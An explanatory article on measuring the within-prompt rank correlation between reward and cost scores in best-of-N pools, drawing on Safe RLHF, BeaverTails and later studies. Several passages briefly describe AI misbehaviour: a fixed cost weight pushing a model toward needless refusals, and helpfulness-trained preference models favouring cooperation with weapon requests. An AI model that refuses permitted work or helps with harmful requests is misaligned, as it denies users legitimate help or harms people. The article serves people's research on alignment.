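# Rank correlation between reward and cost scores within a pool of responses, and disagreement about the best response

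## Reward scores, cost scores and selection from a pool

A large language model's output is partly random, so submitting the same prompt twenty times usually produces twenty different responses. Developers can sample several responses, score each one with a second model, and show the user only the one with the best score. A pool is the set of N responses sampled from one model for one prompt.

Some systems score every response in the pool twice. A reward model gives it a reward score for helpfulness, where higher is better. A cost model gives it a cost score for harmfulness, where lower is better and zero or below counts as safe. The user receives only one response, and the most helpful response in the pool may not be the least harmful.

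Here is an invented pool of five responses to a question about which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix:

| Response | Reward score | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Refuses to discuss the subject | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| B. Names the combinations to avoid and what to do after exposure | 2.1 | −3.5 |
| C. Same as B, with quantities and the gas that each mixture gives off | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| D. Advises the user to read the labels | 0.3 | −5.1 |
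| E. Insults the user and answers nothing | −2.0 | 2.2 |

Selecting by reward alone returns C, which has an unsafe cost score. Selecting by cost alone returns A, a refusal. Discarding every response with a cost above zero and then selecting the remaining response with the highest reward returns B.

### The origin of the two-model set-up

The practice of training separate reward and cost models for a language model goes back to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a group at Peking University. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high reward scores. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall verdict on each pair, which works badly when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The paper's example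 is the question "How to become a serial killer". One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is fuller and better organised. An annotator who has to pick one must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and two annotators may decide differently.

Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, marking it safe if it posed no risk in any of them and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the sister project, defines helpfulness without regard to harm, so an accurate step-by-step recipe for methamphetamine ranks as both helpful and extremely harmful.

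Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed with one another on 69.0 percent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 percent of safety judgements, a modest gain over the 61.7 percent agreement when they gave a single overall preference. In the larger *BeaverTails* set, agreement was only 62.4 percent on helpfulness rankings and 60.9 percent on safety rankings, though it reached 81.7 percent on the safe-or-unsafe label. The reward and cost models therefore learn from annotators who are themselves unsure how to order many pairs.

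### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of contests between two items. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Give each item a positive strength, and let the chance that one item beats another be its share of their combined strength. If the strength of response a to some prompt is exp(R(a)), where R(a) is its reward score, the chance that a judge prefers a to b becomes

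P(a beats b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))) = σ(R(a) − R(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points to 88 percent.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. During training it receives pairs in which a is the response that the annotator preferred, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to reduce the average of

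reward loss = −log σ(R(a) − R(b)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 3.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points lower. Training therefore changes the gap between the scores a lot when they rank the pair wrongly, and very little when they already rank it correctly by a clear margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, because the annotator says which response is better but not how good either one is.

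### The cost model and its zero

A cost model needs something more, because a safety filter has to decide whether a response is acceptable, and "less harmful than the other one" does not settle that. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe/unsafe labels to the loss. Let h be the response in a pair that annotators judged more harmful and g the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for a response with a safe label. Then

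cost loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(g)) − log σ(s(h) · C(h)) − log σ(s(g) · C(g)),

again averaged over the dataset.

The ranking term, −log σ(C(h) − C(g)), is the Bradley–Terry loss from before with the more harmful response as the winner, so cost goes up with harm. In the original notation, the "winning" response of a harmlessness pair is also the more harmful one, which is easy to misread. The two label terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is unsafe and 2.13 if its label is safe.

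Dai and colleagues fit the label terms into the Bradley–Terry model by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An unsafe response y should be judged more harmful than the borderline one, and the probability of this is σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)). A safe response should be judged less harmful, with probability σ(−C(y)). The label terms are the negative logarithms of these two probabilities, which depend only on C(y), so no actual borderline response is needed.

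The ranking and label terms rarely conflict, because the annotation rules of *BeaverTails* placed every harmless response above every harmful one in the harmlessness ranking. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, both kinds of term favor a lower cost score for the safe one. For a pair with two safe responses, the ranking term separates their scores within the range below zero. A cost model can therefore order safe responses, which a yes-or-no safety label could not do. Without that order, a pool of only safe responses would have little variation in cost to correlate with reward.

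In the first of Dai and colleagues' three training rounds, the reward model ordered 78.1 percent of test pairs as annotators had, and the cost model 74.5 percent. The cost model gave 95.6 percent of responses a score with the correct sign. For the unified models, trained on data from all three rounds, the figures were 74.0, 70.4 and 85.8 percent. The sign of a cost score is evidently more reliable than the order of two similar costs. A model that misorders one pair in four will also misplace many responses within a pool, so some of the rankings in any study of this kind are mistaken.

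### Best-of-N selection and its uses

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N sampled responses. The response with the highest reward score is called the argmax of reward, or the reward-best response. The response with the lowest cost score is called the argmin of cost, or the lowest-cost response. In the table, these are C and A, respectively. There is argmax disagreement in a pool when these are two different responses.

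Best-of-N uses extra computation on each prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. Lambert writes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, but he names no product and gives no figures. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model and a cost model on *BeaverTails* and used both to rerank pools of 20 responses from 3-billion-parameter language models. They returned the response with the highest value of reward minus a multiple of cost. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) write that a typical pipeline samples candidates, rejects those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward. Their version returns no answer if every candidate is rejected.

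Selection also happens during training. In rejection sampling, developers generate responses to a large set of prompts, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's early assistant among the systems that used this method, and says the pool usually has 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. A preference built into the score used for selection then ends up in the trained model.

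A reward model that works well in one of these roles may work less well in another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests how accurately reward models judge responses, found that a model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted its usefulness for best-of-N sampling. Accuracy was a weaker predictor of how well the model worked in RLHF, where the details of the training set-up also mattered.

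### Why only differences within a prompt count

Adding 10 to all five reward scores in the table leaves C with the highest reward, and adding 10 to all five costs leaves A with the lowest cost. The Bradley–Terry probability does not change either, since the added constant cancels in the subtraction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state the general rule in *Poolwise*. If R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and b(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then R(x, y) and R(x, y) + b(x) yield the same comparisons within every prompt and the same best-of-N choice. The training loss does not determine b(x), so a response to a question about bleach and a response to a question about tax law are not necessarily equally good if both have a reward of 2.6.

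The constant matters only when a rule compares a score with something outside the pool, such as a safety filter that compares each cost with zero. Adding 10 to every cost in the table leaves A as the lowest-cost response but makes the filter reject all five. The label terms in the cost loss are meant to set the zero point, and the reward loss has no equivalent terms.

The other common case is choosing training data across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, with rewards between 0.2 and 0.9. Taking the five highest scores overall, instead of the best response to each prompt, keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Adding 0.3 to every score for the fifth prompt doesn't change which of its responses is best, but it puts two of them in the overall top five, replacing the only selected response to the first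 prompt and one of the two to the third.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured such an effect on real data. They took 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and selected the 30 percent of responses with the highest reward scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average reward of other, separately sampled responses to the same prompt. The subtraction didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average human rating of the selected set fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points for all six of their main reward models. It fell because some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtraction removed much of that information. The subtraction doesn't affect which response is picked for a single prompt. But because prompts differ in their average reward and average cost, a correlation over all responses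 to all prompts can differ from the correlation within a single pool.

### Two questions about one pool

The reward–cost correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the reward and cost scores within one pool. Unless stated otherwise, it is a rank correlation, computed from the order of the scores rather than their size. Because low cost is good, a positive ρ means that more helpful responses tend to be more harmful, while a negative ρ means that helpfulness and harmlessness go together. Not all published figures follow this convention. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, correlate helpfulness with harmlessness, so a positive number in their paper indicates agreement, and readers have to reverse its sign before comparing it with a reward–cost correlation.

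ρ measures how the two rankings relate over the whole pool, but for a system that returns a single response, all that matters is whether they agree on the best one. In the table, responses A, D, B and C stand in that order on both scores, from lowest to highest, so among those four every gain in helpfulness comes with more harm and ρ is 1. Response E is both useless and harmful, and including it lowers ρ to exactly 0. Including E changes neither selection, because C has the highest reward and A has the lowest cost whether E is in the pool or not.

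## How the within-prompt rank correlation is measured

The following invented pool contains eight responses to one prompt. H is a refusal, and the other seven answer the question. Ranks run from 1 (lowest score) to 8 (highest), and d is the reward rank minus the cost rank.

| Response | Reward score | Cost score | Reward rank | Cost rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
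| B | 2.6 | −0.6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | −2.0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 16 |
| F | 0.2 | −1.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| H | −1.9 | −4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A has the highest reward, but its cost of 2.4 is unsafe. H, the refusal, has the lowest cost. More helpful responses tend to be more harmful in this pool, though B is both helpful and safe, and E has the highest cost with only a middling reward. A rank correlation expresses the strength of such a tendency as a number between −1 and 1.

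### Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. If no two responses have the same score, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)).

The squared differences in the table add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/504 = 0.48.

Kendall's τ is computed from pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the response with the higher reward also has the higher cost, and discordant if it has the lower cost. A and B are concordant, but B and C are discordant because B has more reward and less cost. Of the 28 pairs in the pool, 19 are concordant and 9 are discordant, and τ is the difference divided by the total, or 10/28 = 0.36. In 68 percent of the pairs, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one.

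The version called τ-b allows for ties. If P is the number of concordant pairs, Q the number of discordant pairs, T the number of all pairs, and T_R and T_C the numbers of pairs with equal rewards and equal costs, then

τ-b = (P − Q) / √((T − T_R)(T − T_C)).

Without ties, this is the same as τ. Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ on the same data. For a large sample of normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is about 0.48 and τ is about 0.33. A reader therefore has to know which coefficient a paper used before comparing its number with another.

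Ranks suit best-of-N selection because the selection depends only on the order of the scores. The Pearson correlation of the raw scores in the table is 0.56. If the cost model had given the refusal −12 instead of −4, the Pearson correlation would rise to 0.68, but both rank correlations, the reward-best response and the lowest-cost response would stay the same.

### From one pool to many prompts

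One pool says little about a system, so the measurement covers many prompts:

1. Choose one language model, with one system prompt and one sampling temperature, and draw N independent responses to each prompt.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Compute ρ separately in each pool. If all the responses in a pool have the same reward or the same cost, ρ is undefined. Count these pools and report their number, but do not enter them as zeros.
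4. Report the distribution of ρ over prompts as well as its mean.
5. Bootstrap by prompt. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, keep each prompt's pool whole, and recompute the mean. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval.

The mean ρ can be zero because the two scores are unrelated on every prompt, or because ρ is 0.6 on half of the prompts and −0.6 on the other half. The distribution of ρ across prompts distinguishes these cases. Resampling whole prompts accounts for the similarity between responses to the same prompt. Treating 500 pools of eight as 4,000 independent observations would overstate the certainty of the result.

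No published table of average reward–cost correlations within pools seems to exist, but researchers have used the same procedure on other pairs of scores. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, tested whether a reward model can be used to identify poor responses before they are finished. They sampled a pool of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 100 prompts. Within each prompt, they computed Pearson and Kendall correlations between the rewards of the unfinished responses and those of the finished ones, then plotted the distributions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared reward models with another reward model that stood in for human preferences. They calculated Pearson, Spearman and τ-b on five responses per prompt and averaged each coefficient over prompts.

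### Why the pooled correlation misleads

It is easier to put all the responses to all the prompts in one list and compute a single correlation, but this pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every prompt. Here are three invented prompts with three responses each:

| Prompt | Reward scores | Cost scores | ρ within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | −5.0, −4.6, −4.2 | 1 |
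| The maximum dose of a painkiller | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | −1.5, −1.1, −0.7 | 1 |
| Opening a lock without the key | −1.0, −0.5, 0.0 | 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 | 1 |

Within each prompt, responses with higher rewards also have higher costs. But the Spearman correlation across all nine responses is −0.80, because the bread prompt has high rewards and low costs and the lock prompt has the reverse. Someone who saw only this pooled figure would conclude that more helpful responses are usually less harmful, although choosing among responses to any one of these prompts means trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

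The algebra behind it is short. Write each score as the mean for its prompt plus a deviation from that mean. With pools of equal size, the covariance of reward and cost over all responses is then

total covariance = covariance of the prompt means + average covariance within prompts.

The pooled correlation mixes the prompt means with the deviations from them. Best-of-N depends only on the deviations, since all the candidates for a prompt have the same mean.

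Each prompt's reward scores include an arbitrary constant that shifts the prompt's mean reward, which makes the pooled correlation even less trustworthy. Adding 4 to the three painkiller rewards and 8 to the three lock rewards changes the pooled correlation from −0.80 to 1 but leaves the within-prompt correlations unchanged.

### How large the gap is in practice

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models. The judge, a general language model instructed to grade responses, was GPT-5. It graded four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores already in the dataset.

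The study therefore correlates two measures of overall quality, not reward with cost. A perfect judge would have a correlation of 1 with the reference, whereas a reward–cost correlation has no correct value. The relationship between pooled and within-prompt correlations still applies to reward and cost.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
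| Mean Kendall τ-b within prompts | 0.26 |
| Share of the judge's variance that lies between prompts | 74% |
| Share of the reference's variance that lies between prompts | 81% |
| Pairs of responses to which the judge gave equal grades | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Top-1 accuracy is the proportion of prompts on which the judge's favorite is also the best response by the reference score, with ties broken at random. Guessing among four responses would succeed about 25 percent of the time. Recovery is

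The share of the possible improvement in average quality over a random choice that the judge achieves is (average quality of the judge's choice − average quality of a random choice) / (average quality of the best response − average quality of a random choice).

The share of the available improvement that a judge delivers is 0 percent for a judge no better than chance and 100 percent for a perfect one. This judge delivered about a fifth, even though its pooled correlation of 0.47 would pass for moderate agreement in most validation reports.

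This is because only 26 percent of the judge's variance and 19 percent of the reference's lies within prompts, so the within-prompt correlation has a weight of √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22, in the pooled correlation. It contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received good responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing between four responses to one prompt. Landesberg also proves that for any pooled correlation between 0 and 1, recovery can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

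The 0.27 is a Pearson correlation over the deviations pooled across all 5,000 prompts, with a 95 percent interval of 0.23 to 0.30. Prompts whose responses vary widely in score count for more than prompts whose responses score nearly alike. Averaging one coefficient per prompt, as in the τ-b figure, gives every prompt equal weight. The two methods agree here but can give different results.

The pooled correlation also exceeded the within-prompt correlation for all five judges on a sample of 500 prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.87 pooled and 0.70 within prompts for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 and 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B. The gap was smaller on a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, where the reference was whether the answer was right. Differences between those problems accounted for only 30 percent of the reference variance, and the correlations were 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within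 prompts.

The main experiment is a poor match for a pool as defined here because its four candidates did not all come from the same source. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Mixing sources can change the result a great deal. When Landesberg added a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, though the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. In a small pilot that used a single model, with four fresh samples for each of 24 prompts, the correlation was 0.70 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was only 2.2 percent. With so few prompts, the direction of the gap between the two correlations is more credible than its size.

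Landesberg then tried to recover the information lost in ties by showing the judge two responses at once and asking which was better. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. On pairs that the judge had graded equally but the reference had not, the judge now nearly always chose one response and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that its grades did not record.

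That success was in choosing between two responses, and 500 of the pairs contained an obviously bad one. Pairwise comparison lost its advantage over separate grading when judges compared all six pairs in pools of four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3 percent of the possible gain with pairwise comparisons and 26.2 percent with separate grades. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6 percent with pairwise comparisons and 79.8 percent with separate grades.

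### Small pools

If reward and cost are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's ρ in a pool of N responses is 1/√(N − 1). This is 0.58 for a pool of 4, 0.38 for 8, 0.23 for 20 and 0.13 for 64. The ρ of 0.48 in the table of eight responses is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and unrelated scores would give a value at least that far from zero in roughly one pool in four.

The mean over many prompts is much more precise than ρ for a single prompt. With 500 pools of eight and unrelated scores, its standard error is 0.38/√500, or about 0.02. The observed values of ρ vary more across prompts than the true values do, because sampling error adds to any true differences. Suppose the observed values have a standard deviation of 0.45 in pools of eight. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.45² − 0.38²), or about 0.24, for the true differences. This correction is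 rough because it uses the standard error for unrelated scores, but without it a researcher might mistake chance variation for evidence that helpfulness and harm conflict on some prompts and not on others.

Spearman's ρ is also closer to zero on average in small pools. For normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the expected value of Spearman's ρ is 0.48 in a very large pool, 0.43 in a pool of eight and 0.39 in a pool of four. The expected value of Kendall's τ for the same scores is 0.33 at every pool size, so τ is the safer choice for comparing studies with different N.

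A fixed budget of scored responses can be spent on larger pools or more prompts. Wen and colleagues found that larger pools were generally the better use of the budget for predicting how well a reward model would work in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, though the advantage shrank as the budget grew. For estimating the mean of ρ, however, more prompts are better. If the true correlation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, 500 pools of 8 give a standard error of about 0.022, and 200 pools of 20 give about 0.027. Larger pools are still better for finding out which prompts have a high ρ.

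### Ties

Ties remove information about order. Suppose a safety classifier replaces the cost model and labels the eight responses in the table only as safe or unsafe. A, C, E and G are unsafe, and B, D, F and H are safe. Twelve of the 28 pairs now have equal costs. Of the remaining 16, 10 are concordant and 6 discordant, so τ-b falls from 0.36 to 4/√(28 × 16) = 0.19. For Spearman's ρ, tied responses each take the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ falls from 0.48 to 0.22. The shortcut formula with Σd² is not valid with ties and would give 0.31.

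Learned reward and cost models output numbers with many decimal places, so they seldom give different texts equal scores. Ties are a bigger concern when a language model does the grading. The judge in Landesberg's main experiment used only about 20 different grades, and in about 99 percent of pools more than one response received the highest grade. Twenty grades used equally often would tie only 5 percent of pairs, so most of the ties arose because the judge gave similar responses the same few grades. In a calculation that held the judge's noise constant, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent, while using 5 levels reduced it to 40.8 percent.

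### Noise in the two models

Errors in the scores usually weaken a correlation. In the classical model of measurement error, a score is the true value plus independent noise, and its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true value:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

Wen and colleagues use the same model and the same ratio to describe how far a reward model's scores overstate true quality after selection. If the errors of the reward model and the cost model are also independent of each other, then

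observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reward × reliability of cost).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

A reliability of 0.6 is not unusually low. If true values and noise are normally distributed, a model with that reliability puts about 78 percent of random pairs in the right order. Dai and colleagues' first reward model had about the same accuracy on test pairs, and their cost model's accuracy was a few points lower. The comparison is loose, because the annotators also made errors and the test pairs were not random draws from one pool, but it suggests that the true correlation may be moderate even when the observed one is weak.

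Dividing the observed correlation by 0.6 would undo the attenuation if the reliability is measured within a prompt. Reliability over all prompts is higher. Suppose the true values have a variance of 4 between prompts and 1 within them, and the noise has a variance of 0.67. The reliability is then 5/5.67 = 0.88 over the whole dataset, but 1/1.67 = 0.60 within a prompt. A researcher who used 0.88 for both models would correct an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 instead of 0.50.

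### Biases that both models share

The two models' errors may not be independent. Developers often train both from the same base language model and on the same pairs of responses, so a stylistic feature can affect both scores. If the errors have a correlation e, the observed correlation gains an extra term:

e × √((1 − reliability of reward) × (1 − reliability of cost)).

With reliabilities of 0.6 and e = 0.5, this adds 0.20 to the measured correlation. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be measured as 0.50, because the two distortions cancel out, and a true correlation of zero would be measured as 0.20.

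Length is the most familiar candidate for such a feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how reward relates to length in five reward models. On the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*, the rank correlation between the two was 0.61 for an older model based on DeBERTa and 0.27 for a recent one, Skywork-Llama-8B. On a separate set of 512 prompts with 64 responses each, the within-prompt correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the general pattern that correlations pooled across prompts overstate those within a prompt. Fein and colleagues also warn that a length correction tuned on pooled data may not work for best-of-N.

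If length were the only link between reward and cost, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with length. If both correlations with length were 0.6, the reward–cost correlation would be about 0.36; if both were 0.1, it would be about 0.01. Length therefore probably distorts pooled correlations a lot and within-prompt correlations only a little. However, Fein and colleagues did not test cost models, and length may matter more on some prompts than the average suggests. Several of the newer reward models also penalised long answers to school mathematics problems, and combining a reward model that penalises length with a cost model whose scores rise with length would lower ρ.

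A partial correlation removes the part of ρ explained by length. If reward and cost correlate at 0.30 and each correlates with length at 0.40, the partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.17. A longer response to a dangerous question can be both more useful and more harmful because it contains more detail, so controlling for length may remove part of the trade-off itself.

### Pools of refusals and pools of answers

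The mix of refusals and answers in a pool can affect ρ more than any of these distortions. On a harmful prompt, compliant answers tend to have higher rewards and higher costs than refusals. This difference produces a positive correlation even if reward and cost are unrelated within each group.

The size of this effect has a simple formula. Suppose k of the N responses are refusals, every refusal has a lower reward and a lower cost than every answer, and the scores are otherwise unrelated. The expected value of Spearman's ρ is then

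3k(N − k) / (N² − 1).

For a pool of 20, it is 0 with no refusals, 0.14 with one, 0.27 with two, 0.56 with five and 0.75 with ten. It then falls back to 0 when all 20 are refusals.

In the table of eight responses, H is the only refusal, and it contributes 3 × 1 × 7/63 = 0.33 of the pool's ρ of 0.48. Without H, ρ among the seven answers is 0.21. The contrast between refusals and answers can even hide a relationship of the opposite sign within each group. If a pool has three refusals and three answers, and within each group the more helpful response is always the less harmful one, ρ is −1 in both groups but 0.54 in the whole pool.

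Pools with only one kind of response also have a narrower range of scores, so noise weakens the measured correlation more. Suppose that, for both reward and cost, the true values in a mixed pool have a variance of 0.6 and the noise has a variance of 0.4, so the reliability is 0.6. If the true variance among refusals alone is 0.1, the reliability drops to 0.2. A true correlation of 0.5 among the refusals would then appear as 0.10.

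The same reward and cost models can therefore give very different average values of ρ for two language models. A language model that always refuses some harmful prompts and always answers others may have a ρ near zero on each, while one that refuses each prompt about half the time may have a ρ near 0.75. The effect is weaker or absent for harmless prompts, because refusing to give a bread recipe lowers the reward without making the response much safer. Comparing two averages requires knowing the proportion of refusals in each pool, and preferably a separate ρ for the answers alone.

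## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

On a dangerous question, a pool that mixes refusals with full answers usually has a positive ρ, because refusals are safer but less helpful. Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends. Some think helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in general, so developers have to score them separately and decide how much of one to give up for the other. Others think the two conflict only on some prompts, and that even then the conflict depends on which responses the model can produce.

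### The case for a general conflict

In an influential early paper from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. In some conversations, people asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. Preference models (another name for reward models) trained on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance when tested on the other.

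Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so a model that scores well below that has learned a rule that is wrong for the new comparisons. This probably happens because models trained on helpfulness comparisons learn to favor full cooperation, even when a user wants to build a weapon, and models trained on harmlessness comparisons learn to favor evasion, even when a user wants a recipe.

This is weaker evidence about single prompts than it first appears, because the two kinds of comparison came from different conversations. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that under 1 percent of prompts in the parts of the dataset they used appeared in both halves, and that no pair of responses had opposite rankings in the two halves. The failure to transfer means that one simple ranking rule doesn't suit both kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show whether the more helpful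 of two responses to the same prompt tends to be the more harmful one.

Safe RLHF addresses that question more directly, because annotators judged each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the serial-killer example from Dai and colleagues, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, so a pool of just those two has a ρ of 1. Annotators agreed with one another somewhat more often on the separate questions than on a single overall verdict. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but less than 80 percent of the overall verdicts.

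Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to annotators' confusion over how to weigh the two goals. That is plausible, but agreement may also rise simply because a narrower question is easier to answer, even if the goals never conflict. Dai and colleagues found stronger evidence of a conflict when they trained a language model on the overall verdicts. The model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

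### Fixed and adaptive weights

The simplest way to train on both reward and cost scores is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtract the result from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights, 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. With weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above, training improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but produced smaller gains than Safe RLHF.

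Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training. It sets a limit on average cost and looks for the model with the highest average reward that stays within the limit. In mathematical form, it solves

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−average reward + λ × (average cost + d)],

where d is a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. If average cost plus d is above zero, a larger λ increases the expression, so λ rises and the next updates put more emphasis on safety. If it is below zero, λ shrinks and training concentrates on helpfulness. A fixed weight can't respond in this way. A weight large enough to correct an unsafe model continues to penalise cost after the model has become safe, which pushes it towards needless refusals.

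Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, with new attack prompts from the second round on. Human annotators labelled 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual responses can still be unsafe.

Helpfulness improved as well. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, human judges placed the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, the final model would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness. Alpaca-7B evidently had plenty of room to improve on both before any trade-off became unavoidable. The evaluation included many prompts that the researchers designed to elicit harm, so these figures describe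 performance on difficult prompts rather than in ordinary use.

The fixed-weight experiment is also compatible with a ρ of zero. Even if reward and cost are unrelated within each pool, a system that puts more weight on cost will pass over some of the most helpful responses because they are not the safest. A trade-off between settings of λ therefore doesn't imply that helpful responses tend to be harmful.

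### What later comparisons found

Training on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness has worked reasonably well. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the *BeaverTails* dataset, with 166,800 preference judgements. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on separate labels and, for comparison, on single overall verdicts. For all three, separate labels gave higher win rates against the starting models on both goals. Alpaca2's win rate was 87.4 percent with separate labels and 84.3 percent with single verdicts on helpfulness, and 94.0 and 88.6 percent on harmlessness. But they used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the single verdicts, so the training method may account for part of the gain.

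The adaptive weight has a more mixed record. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared Safe RLHF with two methods that train on each goal separately, then combine the results. Reward Soup trains one copy of a language model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters. Their own method, Preference Vector, trains copies for and against each goal and adds the differences between them to the original model. The table gives average helpfulness, then average harmlessness, as scored by Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. Harmlessness is the cost score with its sign reversed, so higher is better for both numbers.

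| Language model | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup | Preference Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.936, 5.041 | 0.456, 4.757 | 1.385, 3.585 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.577, 5.444 | 1.814, 5.573 | 2.003, 3.250 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.688, 1.692 | −1.805, 2.900 | 1.342, 2.465 |

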